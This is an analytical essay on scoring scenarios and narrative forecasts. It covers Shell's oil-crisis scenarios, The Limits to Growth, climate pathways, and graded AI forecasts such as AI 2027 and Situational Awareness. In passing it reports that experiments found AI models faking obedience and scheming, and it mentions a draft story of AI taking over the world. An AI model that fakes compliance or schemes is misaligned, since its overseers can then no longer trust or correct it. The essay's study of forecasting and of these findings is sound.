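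Reading a single scenario may also change which policies people support. The transport specialists came to favour policies that worked in the scenario they had been given, and a minister who reads only *Europe 2031* will probably become more supportive of data centres in the same way. The third transport trial suggests that a minister who also read a scenario in which AI progress stalls, and another in which good open models stay available, would shift towards policies that are easy to scale up or stop, such as securing land and grid connections before ordering chips. The extra scenarios probably wouldn't make the minister feel less certain, though, and reading two opposite scenarios could make the minister feel more certain.

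Readers can protect themselves a little by writing down how likely they think the ending is before they start reading. If their estimate is much higher when they finish, they can check whether they can name the fact or mechanism that changed their mind, and whether they would still believe it if it came from a dull report. They can also spend as long on how the ending could fail to happen as the author spent on how it happens, and check that their probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to 100%.

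Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning people to read either *AI 2027* in full, a one-page summary of its argument, a set of contrasting scenarios, or nothing, and then asking everyone to estimate the probability of the same few events. If the full story raised estimates much more than the summary did, the difference would come from the storytelling, since both groups would have read the same argument. Asking again three months later would show whether the effect lasted.

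## How older scenarios compared with what happened

A vivid story can make readers overconfident and still turn out right. To find out how often that happens, researchers need scenarios old enough to check. Planners' favourite example is Shell's warning of the 1973 oil crisis.

### Did Shell foresee the oil shock?

According to Shell's history of its own scenarios (2013), the company's decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it" when Arab states cut off oil during the Yom Kippur War in October 1973.

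The planners were right that producing countries would hold back oil. They expected supply to break down in 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation, but it happened two years earlier. Their price estimates were much less accurate. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist just after the embargo began, recounts this period in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. A Shell study from January 1971 had put the price no higher than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years after that study, the highest price in any of the scenarios was $6.15, in "Energy Crisis". The actual price then quadrupled to more than $11, so the highest scenario price was little more than half of it. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10 to $12, but that is his own recollection.

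Shell had little time to act on the warning. Wack presented the scenarios to top managers in September 1972, 13 months before the embargo, and new oil facilities took about five years to bring into service. In that time Shell could cancel or postpone projects but not build much. This fits Jefferson's account, in which the scenarios mostly discouraged heavy investment in refineries and chemical plants. According to Wack, Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently.

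The scenarios influenced some expensive decisions at Shell. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said the planners' work had led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a new kind of nuclear reactor. It gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. Any assessment that credits the scenarios with Shell's good decisions should also include this investment.

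Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) calls the link between scenarios and Shell's success questionable. Most of the evidence comes from Shell's planners and from business writers who made money from the story. Fosbrook also says that Jefferson and two other former Shell employees, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, treat the claim that scenarios let Shell anticipate the oil crises as an urban legend. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) says that the scenarios were never really about prediction and that top managers largely ignored them in the 1980s. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) accepts much of Fosbrook's criticism, but Turnbull found evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts influenced the company. He also found signs in British government archives that they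 influenced how ministers responded to the crisis.

Turnbull notes that other oil companies besides Shell also warned governments about shortages. Madureira, who studied whether Western analysts could have foreseen the shock, credits Wack and his colleague Ted Newland with guessing what was coming, but gives the same credit to James Akins, an American diplomat. It was therefore possible to reach the same conclusion without Shell's method. Showing that scenarios made Shell more successful would require comparing it with similar companies that didn't use them, and a single crisis offers very few comparisons.

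### Grading lists of predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, describes the book as a compilation of five years of work at Kahn's Hudson Institute. In it, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century, including two-way pocket phones and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

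Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight technologists and futurists grade the list of 100 forecasts. They judged fewer than 50 to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, but none of the other eight fields reached 50%. Albright attributes the difference to a sustained trend in computing. Falling costs made further innovation cheaper and allowed more people to contribute, which kept the trend going.

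The Brier score shows how overconfident the list was. Suppose "very likely" means 90%, and 45 of the 100 innovations arrived on time. The score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45.

Kahn and Wiener scored 0.17 on computers and communications, where 80% of their forecasts were correct. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so they knew something useful about that field, though they were a little overconfident. The list tests their technology forecasts, not their scenarios, which are elsewhere in the book and harder to grade.

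The philanthropist Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, wanted to know how well thoughtful people had predicted developments somewhat like advanced AI. He needed authors who weren't famous only because they had been right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". One success was Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

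This result is mildly encouraging for a single author writing about the distant future, but readers have disputed some of the grades. The share of correct predictions also means little unless the grader judges how hard they were, because an author could score very well by predicting only things that were almost certain. Arb graded separate claims, so the result doesn't show whether the writers could have combined them into an accurate story.

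No one seems to have published a comparable grading of the best-known government series, the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports. The council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, publishes a report every four years that looks 15 to 20 years ahead. According to The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), the first report, from 1997, correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. But it also predicted that military tension on the Korean peninsula would end. According to The Washington Times (2012), an early report warned of terrorist attacks on American facilities abroad but didn't mention al-Qaeda or an attack on American soil.

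Anyone can support either verdict by choosing examples like these. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a better approach, a method for scoring vaguely worded forecasts, and found ten other intelligence products reasonably well calibrated. Researchers could apply the method to every prediction in the older *Global Trends* reports.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a set of scenarios made with World3, a computer model that links population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. In its "standard run", growth continues into the 21st century, and then resources become scarce and industrial output and population collapse.

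The Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the scenarios with events in 2008 and again in 2012. As Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, summarise his work, the standard run was the best fit to the first 30 years of data and then to the first 40. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with a 2005 version of the model and four scenarios:

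| Scenario | Main assumption | What happens later | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The original estimate of natural resources | Collapse, as resources run short | Not among the closest |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice as many resources | Collapse, caused by pollution | Among the two closest |
| Comprehensive technology | Very rapid technical progress | Growth stops, followed by a decline but no collapse | Among the two closest |
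| Stabilised world | New technology and deliberate limits on growth | The smallest declines | Furthest away |

Only one of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios ends in collapse, although people often cite these studies as evidence that the world is heading for one. She also found that the differences in fit were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. The scenarios diverge mainly in future years.

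Suppose one scenario puts industrial output at 150 in 2020 and another puts it at 153, and the measurements have a typical error of 5. If the measured figure is exactly 150, the first scenario fits perfectly. But the data are only about 1.2 times as likely under the first scenario as under the second:

e^(3² / (2 × 5²)) = e^0.18 ≈ 1.2.

A reader who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 55%. If the scenarios put output at 90 and 160 in 2040, a single measurement that year will show which is right.

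Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted the model's inputs to match the data as closely as possible. The adjusted model still produces a collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. This result is weaker support for a collapse than it may seem, because past data can't test the equations that turn growth into collapse. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios both show growth stopping within about a decade of her study, a prediction that readers can check fairly soon.

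### Emissions and the highest pathway

Climate researchers have published scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, and the reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rely on them. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared four series of these scenarios with actual global carbon dioxide emissions. The scenarios were not systematically too high or too low. Actual emissions followed a medium-high path, well within the scenarios' range.

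The result of the comparison depends heavily on how many years it covers. Emissions rose so quickly in the early 2000s, mostly because of China, that some researchers thought even the highest scenarios were too low, but growth later slowed. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, found that emissions over three decades had stayed near the middle of the scenario ranges and concluded that the highest scenarios looked less and less likely.

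A correct world total can also hide errors that cancel out. Pedersen and Santos (2020) point out that emissions from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were close to those in the most severe scenarios. Emissions from the rich countries must have been low relative to the scenarios for the total to end up in the middle. The scenarios would therefore have been less useful to a planner in India or Germany than the global comparison suggests.

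The fiercest argument is about RCP8.5, the highest of the pathways that the IPCC used in its 2013–14 reports (the number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre). Many studies called it "business as usual", so readers expected it to happen without new climate policies. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it had always been a high-end case. It would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century and would lead to almost 5°C of warming, whereas existing policies pointed to about 3°C.

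Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's total, a closer match than any of the alternatives gave. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from clearing land, and that fossil fuel emissions had been lower than in the pathway.

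Schwalm's defence has the same weakness as the studies of *The Limits to Growth*, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020. The argument about coal is more informative, since it concerns what would have to happen next. Hausfather and Peters are right about the label, though an engineer may still have good reason to test a sea wall design against RCP8.5. The dispute also shows that people may still choose one scenario as the forecast when the scenario writers decline to give probabilities.

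### Why a set of futures rarely fails

In 1977 Shell's planners wrote three scenarios. In "Carter Miracle", President Carter's moral leadership restored confidence. "Convalescence" described a slow recovery. In "Relapse", inflation rose sharply and conflict in the Middle East shook the world economy. The Iranian revolution and another oil shock followed two years later. Admirers can cite "Relapse" as evidence of foresight, but Jefferson complains that Wack and Newland were "incorrigible optimists" who ignored warnings about the Middle East. Both views can be right, because the scenarios included the danger but gave managers no reason to take it more seriously than "Carter Miracle".

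A set of scenarios, judged by its closest scenario, will also tend to look more accurate than a single forecast based on the same knowledge. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100. A forecaster who knows only this and guesses 50 will be wrong by 25 on average. If a planner instead writes six evenly spaced scenarios, at about 8, 25, 42, 58, 75 and 92, the closest will be wrong by about 4 on average, a sixth of the forecaster's error.

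A useful test must therefore be one that a set of scenarios could fail. The simplest is whether events went outside the range. Wack reproduces a 1978 forecast of world oil demand from a major oil company other than Shell, with a high and a low line. By 1984, actual demand was far below the low line. The highest oil price Shell considered in January 1973 failed the same test, as did the lower limit for AI capability in Britain's 2023 scenarios, which AI passed years early. A planner can avoid this failure by making the range very wide, so the range also has to be narrow enough to rule something out.

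Scenarios can miss the actual combination of outcomes even if each outcome falls within its range. For its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science kept 13 of 32 combinations and published five. If it had chosen at random, the real future would have had a 41% chance of being among the 13 and a 16% chance of being among the five. A match would be some evidence that the experts chose better than chance. If the real future is one of the 19 combinations they ruled out, they were wrong about how the world works.

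Another test is whether the planners named the variable that turned out to matter. It should be one of the few that separate the scenarios. Finding it afterwards in an appendix doesn't count, because a long list of drivers will include almost anything. Shell passes this test for the 1973 oil shock, because its planners had built their analysis around the oil producers' motives before anyone knew the outcome.

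A set should also do better than simply extending the trend. The comparison has to use all the scenarios, since choosing the closest one afterwards gives the set the unfair advantage described above. Statisticians have a score that does this, the continuous ranked probability score. With equal weight on each scenario, it is

score = (average distance from the scenarios to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between scenarios),

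where the second average covers every ordered pair, including each scenario paired with itself. A lower score is better. For a single forecast the second part is zero, so the score is just the size of the error.

Suppose a trend points to 100, four scenarios give 60, 90, 140 and 200, and the outcome is 150.

| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 150 − 100 | 50 |
| Closest scenario, chosen afterwards | 150 − 140 | 10 |
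| Whole set | 52.5 − ½ × 58.75 | 23 |

The set beats the trend, but by much less than if only its best scenario were counted. If the outcome had been 105, the trend would have scored 5 and the set 18. In the earlier example with six scenarios, the set's average score is 17, against 25 for the single guess. That smaller advantage is deserved because the set reflected the uncertainty. Planners who think equal weights misrepresent their views can supply their own weights.

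This test needs more than one surprising year. Wack quotes a study of American economic forecasters that found they did well for more than half of the period after 1970 but made large errors on four occasions. For 1982, for example, the median forecast was 2.1% growth, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Scenarios tend to look best at such turning points, and people remember turning points. A fair comparison would also include the quiet years, when forecasts based on the trend were right and some companies had spent money preparing for a crisis that didn't come.

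Planners rarely publish a trend forecast alongside their scenarios, which makes the two hard to compare. Wack's sets of scenarios usually included one, called the "surprise-free" scenario. In 1971 his team copied it almost unchanged from Shell's existing forecasts, so it is a record, made before the oil shock, of what Shell would have expected without the other scenarios.

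## Scoring a narrative forecast

A set of scenarios rarely fails outright. A single dated story is easier to test because it makes dozens of claims that events can contradict, but someone first has to turn the story into a list that a stranger could check:

1. Extract the claims. Write down every statement that could prove false, with the date the author gave it.
2. Decide how to settle each claim before looking up the answer. Which event or number counts, by when, and according to which source?
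3. Grade correctness. Arb Research, which graded the science-fiction writers, gave 2 points for clearly right, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right and 0 for clearly wrong.
4. Grade difficulty. On Arb's scale, 1 means that people generally knew it already, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but on trend, 4 that it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to go on.
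5. Compare the result with what informed people expected when the author was writing.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) used Arb's scales to grade the first three years of Kokotajlo's 2021 story. He spent about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search.

### How each step can mislead

Graders don't agree on what counts as one claim. One sentence by Kokotajlo arguably makes four: that the biggest AI models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up much of Nvidia's output. AI graders are also inconsistent. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer asked GPT-4o to list the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov and got between 6 and 17, depending on the run.

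How predictions are grouped can change the result. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was moving at 58–66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category, but at 75% or more when averaged over individual predictions.

Claims that stand or fall together also make a long list look like more evidence than it is. If *n* claims have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

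*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 35 claims and a correlation of only 0.2, that is 35 / 7.8, or about 4.5.

Vague wording makes the second step harder. The 2024 section of *What 2026 looks like* describes China and the United States in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls. The actual controls began in 2022. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, lists this as one of the story's few errors, while Collier counts it as a success with the wrong year. Read literally, the forecast has the right year, because the two countries were still in that battle in 2024.

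Even a numerical forecast can be hard to score. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Spicer first compared this with a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴, which would make the prediction 14 times too high. A commenter pointed him to Grok-2, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁵, so the prediction was less than twice Grok-2's figure. Grok-2 was the right comparison because it was the bigger model and the prediction was about the largest run.

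A careful forecaster can also misjudge whether a prediction came true. Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and within months it said the prediction had clearly failed. On a closer look, the result was more ambiguous.

Graders who know the outcome can usually find something that resembles the prediction. Kokotajlo had imagined Mormons building a separate conservative internet. Commenting on Spicer's grading in 2025, he admitted that this "totally didn't happen", then joked that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were on track. Hindsight also makes predictions seem easier than they were, since almost everything about chatbots now sounds obvious. Someone who hasn't seen the correctness grades should rate difficulty, preferably using only documents from the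 time.

Arb and Spicer multiply the two grades to get a "smartness" score from 0 to 10. This rewards risky guesses, since a claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right earns 3 points on average, while a certain claim of difficulty 1 earns 2. A wrong claim also scores 0 whether it was about something every expert knew or something hard to predict.

### *What 2026 looks like*

Spicer found 35 claims for 2022 to 2024:

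| Year | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Mean correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

He made an adding error in his published totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong. He also gives the mean correctness as 1.43, slightly more than his yearly figures imply. He revised several grades after talking to Lifland, so the mean may come from a different version of the grades.

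The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. A story written year by year should become less accurate as it goes on, but there are too few claims here to show this convincingly. If the claims were independent and equally likely to be right in both years, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in nine.

Spicer compares Kokotajlo's correctness score of 1.43 with Asimov's 0.82, but calls the comparison somewhat unfair. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo less than four. Asimov's claims were also harder. Dividing each man's smartness score (3.37 for Kokotajlo, 2.50 for Asimov) by his correctness score gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned him points. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend", and about 3.0 for Asimov. However, different people judged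 the difficulty, and Kokotajlo's grader judged it after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar.

The annual State of AI Report is a closer comparison. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them all. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. With half credit for those partly right, the report scores 57%, against 67% for Kokotajlo, who was mostly looking further ahead. But the report predicts named events and thresholds, while Kokotajlo's 35 claims include some as vague as "the hype is building".

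According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the best-known forecast of AGI's arrival at the time was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which centred on the 2050s. Kokotajlo's median was 2029. He expected computing costs to fall and algorithms to improve about 50% faster in the near term than Cotra did, but he based his trends in computing costs on her forecast, so she deserves part of the credit for those numbers.

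In June 2026, he went through the story with Collier, and they agreed on several successes. Chatbot companies earned enough in 2023 to cover their training costs, and the chip controls came. He had described "bureaucracies", in which several AI components check and call on one another, and developers now build agent systems in much the same way. He also thinks the story was right to open 2026 with the arrival of the AI assistant. He admits he was partly lucky with the exact years.

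He was wrong about these:

- AI-powered propaganda would transform politics, with language models trained to shift people's opinions.
- The internet would split into territories, each with its own censorship and its own AI.
- New chip factories would end the shortage by 2024. In fact it got worse. Spicer counted seven new factories from 2022 to 2024, none of which could make the most advanced chips.
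- Developers would get useful agents by training language models on games, starting with the board game Diplomacy. They used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead.

Graders can disagree about the same prediction even when they know what happened. Spicer calls the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive. Collier lists it among those that didn't come true, because developers did train some bigger models.

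### What the social misses have in common

Spicer skimmed the list and had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society. Kokotajlo's errors partly fit this. He thinks the propaganda techniques he described are possible, and explains why they were used less than he feared. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be moderating political speech in a left-wing direction. He assumed they would continue with better tools and that conservatives would build their own. Instead, companies moderated less, and some switched sides. It is also difficult to measure whether an AI has changed a user's mind, which a company would need to do before it could train the AI to change minds.

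Both social misses therefore happened because Kokotajlo extended a political trend that depended on people continuing to make the same choices. Both also assumed powerful propaganda, without which there was little reason for the internet to divide or for governments to become unable to act, as they do in the story. A grader who counts each miss separately penalizes the same mistake several times.

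Kokotajlo's predictions did best where companies could make money from the next technical step, and worst where somebody had to want something unprofitable or build it unusually fast. This division fits his record better than one between technical and social predictions. His prediction about games was technical, but it failed for an economic reason, because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft. Kokotajlo says he should have done that calculation. His prediction about the number of people using chatbots was social, and it was too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions in 2026 and now puts the figure in the billions.

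Nobody has measured the effect of AI propaganda well. Kokotajlo thinks it could be negligible or as large as he predicted, so the grade of "wrong" is less certain for the propaganda prediction than for the one about chip factories.

These grades don't cover the boldest part of the story, an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over the world that year. He revealed this in a later note on the post. The draft came from the same reasoning as his forecasts for 2022 to 2026, which matters for readers who trust him because of those forecasts.

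### Why calibration needs probabilities

Spicer found 54% of the claims fully correct. Whether that is good calibration depends on how confident Kokotajlo was, and he didn't say. He only made clear that he didn't expect everything to happen. These three invented authors all wrote the same story and got the same 19 claims right:

| Probabilities given in advance | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all 35 claims | 0.38 |
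| 55% for all 35 claims | 0.25 |
| 80% for 20 claims, of which 16 were right, and 20% for the other 15, of which 3 were right | 0.16 |

The first was badly overconfident. The second was well calibrated but didn't distinguish strong claims from weak ones, while the third did. Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for texts like Asimov's, which don't state probabilities. If a grader adds the probabilities after the event, the score mostly reflects the grader's judgment.

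An author can make a narrative forecast easier to score by publishing it with a table that gives each claim a date, a test and a probability. Some of the probabilities should be low, because a story needs details the author doesn't expect to come true. The table also has to show which claims depend on others. If the author gives 80% to "the conservative internet runs on outdated AI, given that it exists", and the conservative internet never exists, the grader should cancel the claim rather than mark it wrong.

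Even then, scoring one story gives little evidence of how well calibrated its forecaster is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent claims, each with 80% confidence, will get between 13 and 19 of them right about 95% of the time.

### *Situational Awareness*

Several reviewers have graded Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) reports the verdict of a group of friends who read them a year after publication. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI, do most of the analysis in March. *A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) built on Harris's work in June, also with a lot of help from Claude, so the two assessments aren't independent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) is a longer critique, based mainly on evidence up to May.

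They agree that investment and computing power have kept up with his predictions or exceeded them. They, and the readers who commented, disagree about much of the rest:

| Prediction | More favourable grade | Less favourable grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025/26 | On track (*A Two-Year Scorecard*) | True of exams, otherwise ambiguous (AGI Friday) |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Close, with months to go (a commenter) | Behind, at $60 billion at best (Harris) |
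| The US and China race each other | Most details right (Harris) | No real race, as Chinese companies mostly copy (a commenter) |
| Open models fall behind | Perhaps the right mechanism but the wrong conclusion (the scorecard's author, in a comment) | Wrong (*A Two-Year Scorecard*) |
| An American government AGI project by 2027/28 | Still open (*A Two-Year Scorecard*) | Mostly unfulfilled so far (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*) |

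The score for the revenue claim depends on how the claim is read. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI would "drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies", which could mean each company or all of them together. Harris also graded the claim three months early. If revenue was doubling every six months, $60 billion in March would become about $85 billion by the end of June, which still misses the forecast by a small margin.

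Graders reached opposite verdicts on safety because they graded different claims. Harris found that safety was about as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had warned. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes that his optimism that researchers could solve the safety problem has probably aged worse than anything else in the essays, because later experiments found AI models faking obedience and scheming.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also makes the strongest case for scoring technical and political predictions separately. Aschenbrenner expected AI to improve by "thinking" for longer before it answers, and OpenAI released such a model a few months later. He also expected electricity to become the main limit on data centres. But the AI companies didn't merge into a national project, Congress didn't appropriate trillions, and democracies didn't form a coalition to build AGI. Washington loosened its controls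 on chip exports when he had expected it to tighten them. The critique concludes that dated stories work for regular processes, such as the growth of computing power, but not for elections or alliances.

This fits Kokotajlo's record, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the political claims. Several of them were advice from Aschenbrenner that governments didn't take, and not necessarily failed forecasts. The political claims also have later deadlines, in some cases the end of the decade. And Aschenbrenner did make one successful prediction about behaviour. He expected technology companies to burn natural gas despite their climate pledges, and Meta has since ordered ten gas plants. As with Kokotajlo, the prediction was right where it matched financial incentives.

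*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says that anyone who read specialist chip analysts and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of the technical predictions. Aschenbrenner's contribution was to put them together and commit to dates.

### The forecasts nobody remembers

People mostly look up an old forecast when it has turned out well. Suppose 200 people had written detailed AI stories in 2021. Ten were skilled and each had a 40% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo, while the other 190 each had a 2% chance. On average, four skilled authors and about four lucky ones would succeed, and nobody would mention the rest. A reader who found one of the successful stories in 2026 should therefore put the chance that its author was skilled at about 50%, compared with 5% for an author picked at random.

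The real numbers are unknown, but very few people seem to have published anything as detailed in 2021, which makes pure luck less likely. OpenAI also hired Kokotajlo a year later, before events could confirm much of the story. Selection is a smaller problem for *Situational Awareness*, which was influential well before anyone could check it. The greater risk there is that a grader choosing from 165 pages of claims will tend to pick those with numbers.

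Several forecasters can also be right for the same reason. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. In such a period, almost anyone who predicted rapid progress looks wise. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both predicted it, but their success is little evidence of how well they judge China or Congress.

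Collectors can also favor failed forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) accepts only forecasts that have failed or are still open, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The archive shows that experts have been far too optimistic, but it can't show how often because it excludes successes.

The remedy is to choose which forecasters to grade without looking at their results, as Karnofsky did for Cold Takes when he picked the science-fiction writers. Grading every forecast in a series, as the State of AI Report does, also works. For an author already known for one success, the best test is the next forecast, because readers will know about it before they know how it turns out.

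## AI 2027 compared with events so far

Kokotajlo's next forecast was *AI 2027*. In February 2026, he and Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They were grading their own work, but they published every quantitative prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check their calculations.

They mainly wanted to know how fast AI was progressing compared with the story. The measure they used, the pace multiplier, is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted, which comes to

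pace multiplier = time a change took in the story / time it took in reality.

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation rose at about a third of the scenario's pace (a multiplier of 2/6, or 0.33).

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers by category, got between 58% and 66% depending on the method, and summarized this as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They trust those figures less, which seems right, because they give more weight to topics about which the story made more predictions.

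In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave 70–90%. Part of the rise may be because the team dropped expired predictions from the August list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been a clear miss.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, estimated that progress was only about a month behind the scenario, because predictions for August had come true by the end of September. The scenario was then only six months old, so a one-month lag would mean that five months of predicted progress took six. That is about 83% of the predicted pace, which is within the range the AI 2027 team later gave.

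### What the average hides

The parts of the average differ a great deal.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% at the start of the scenario, and AI 2027 predicted it would reach 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points out of the predicted 13, or about a fifth.

METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster (1.04 times the pace) than in a central run of the AI 2027 team's 2025 model, adjusted to the scenario's speed. It grew clearly more slowly (0.66 times the pace) than the faulty curve the team first put on its website.

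**Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation lagged.

Computing power grew mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure, since companies no longer publish such figures.

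AI was speeding up AI research much less than AI 2027 had forecast. Most of the gap arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which meant the scenario had started from too high a level.

The speed-up of AI research matters most, because the whole plot depends on it. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this speed-up was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply from the *AI 2027* side pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is fair evidence that AI is useful in general, since customers pay for AI that works, but it doesn't answer the objection about research, which was correct in early 2026.

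Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 held up better. Personal-assistant agents appeared but few people used them, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. AI 2027 also predicted that people would give these agents instructions through chat programs such as Slack, but its authors saw no sign of that on a large scale.

### What the multiplier implies

In the story, the takeoff begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 33 months after it. Dividing both by the multiplier gives new dates:

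| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than these because they thought companies probably couldn't keep increasing their computing power and research staff as quickly as they had been. Progress would then slow unless AI made up the difference. When they used their newer model to adjust the 65% figure for this, their predicted takeoff date moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

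A pace below 1 isn't necessarily a bad result for the authors, because they chose a scenario in which AGI arrives earlier than in their own median forecasts. AI 2027 reaches AGI in late 2027, about 31 months after publication, while Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Taking the middle of each year, those medians implied paces of about 0.8 and 0.4. Progress at 0.75 was therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

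A more basic problem with the calculation is that a multiplier measured in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about the pace of progress after that. AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends through those two years, and its story speeds up from 2027 because AIs do the research. If AI never speeds up research much, progress could match the story until the end of 2026 and then fall far behind it.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

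The best evidence on this came in November 2026, after METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

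The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

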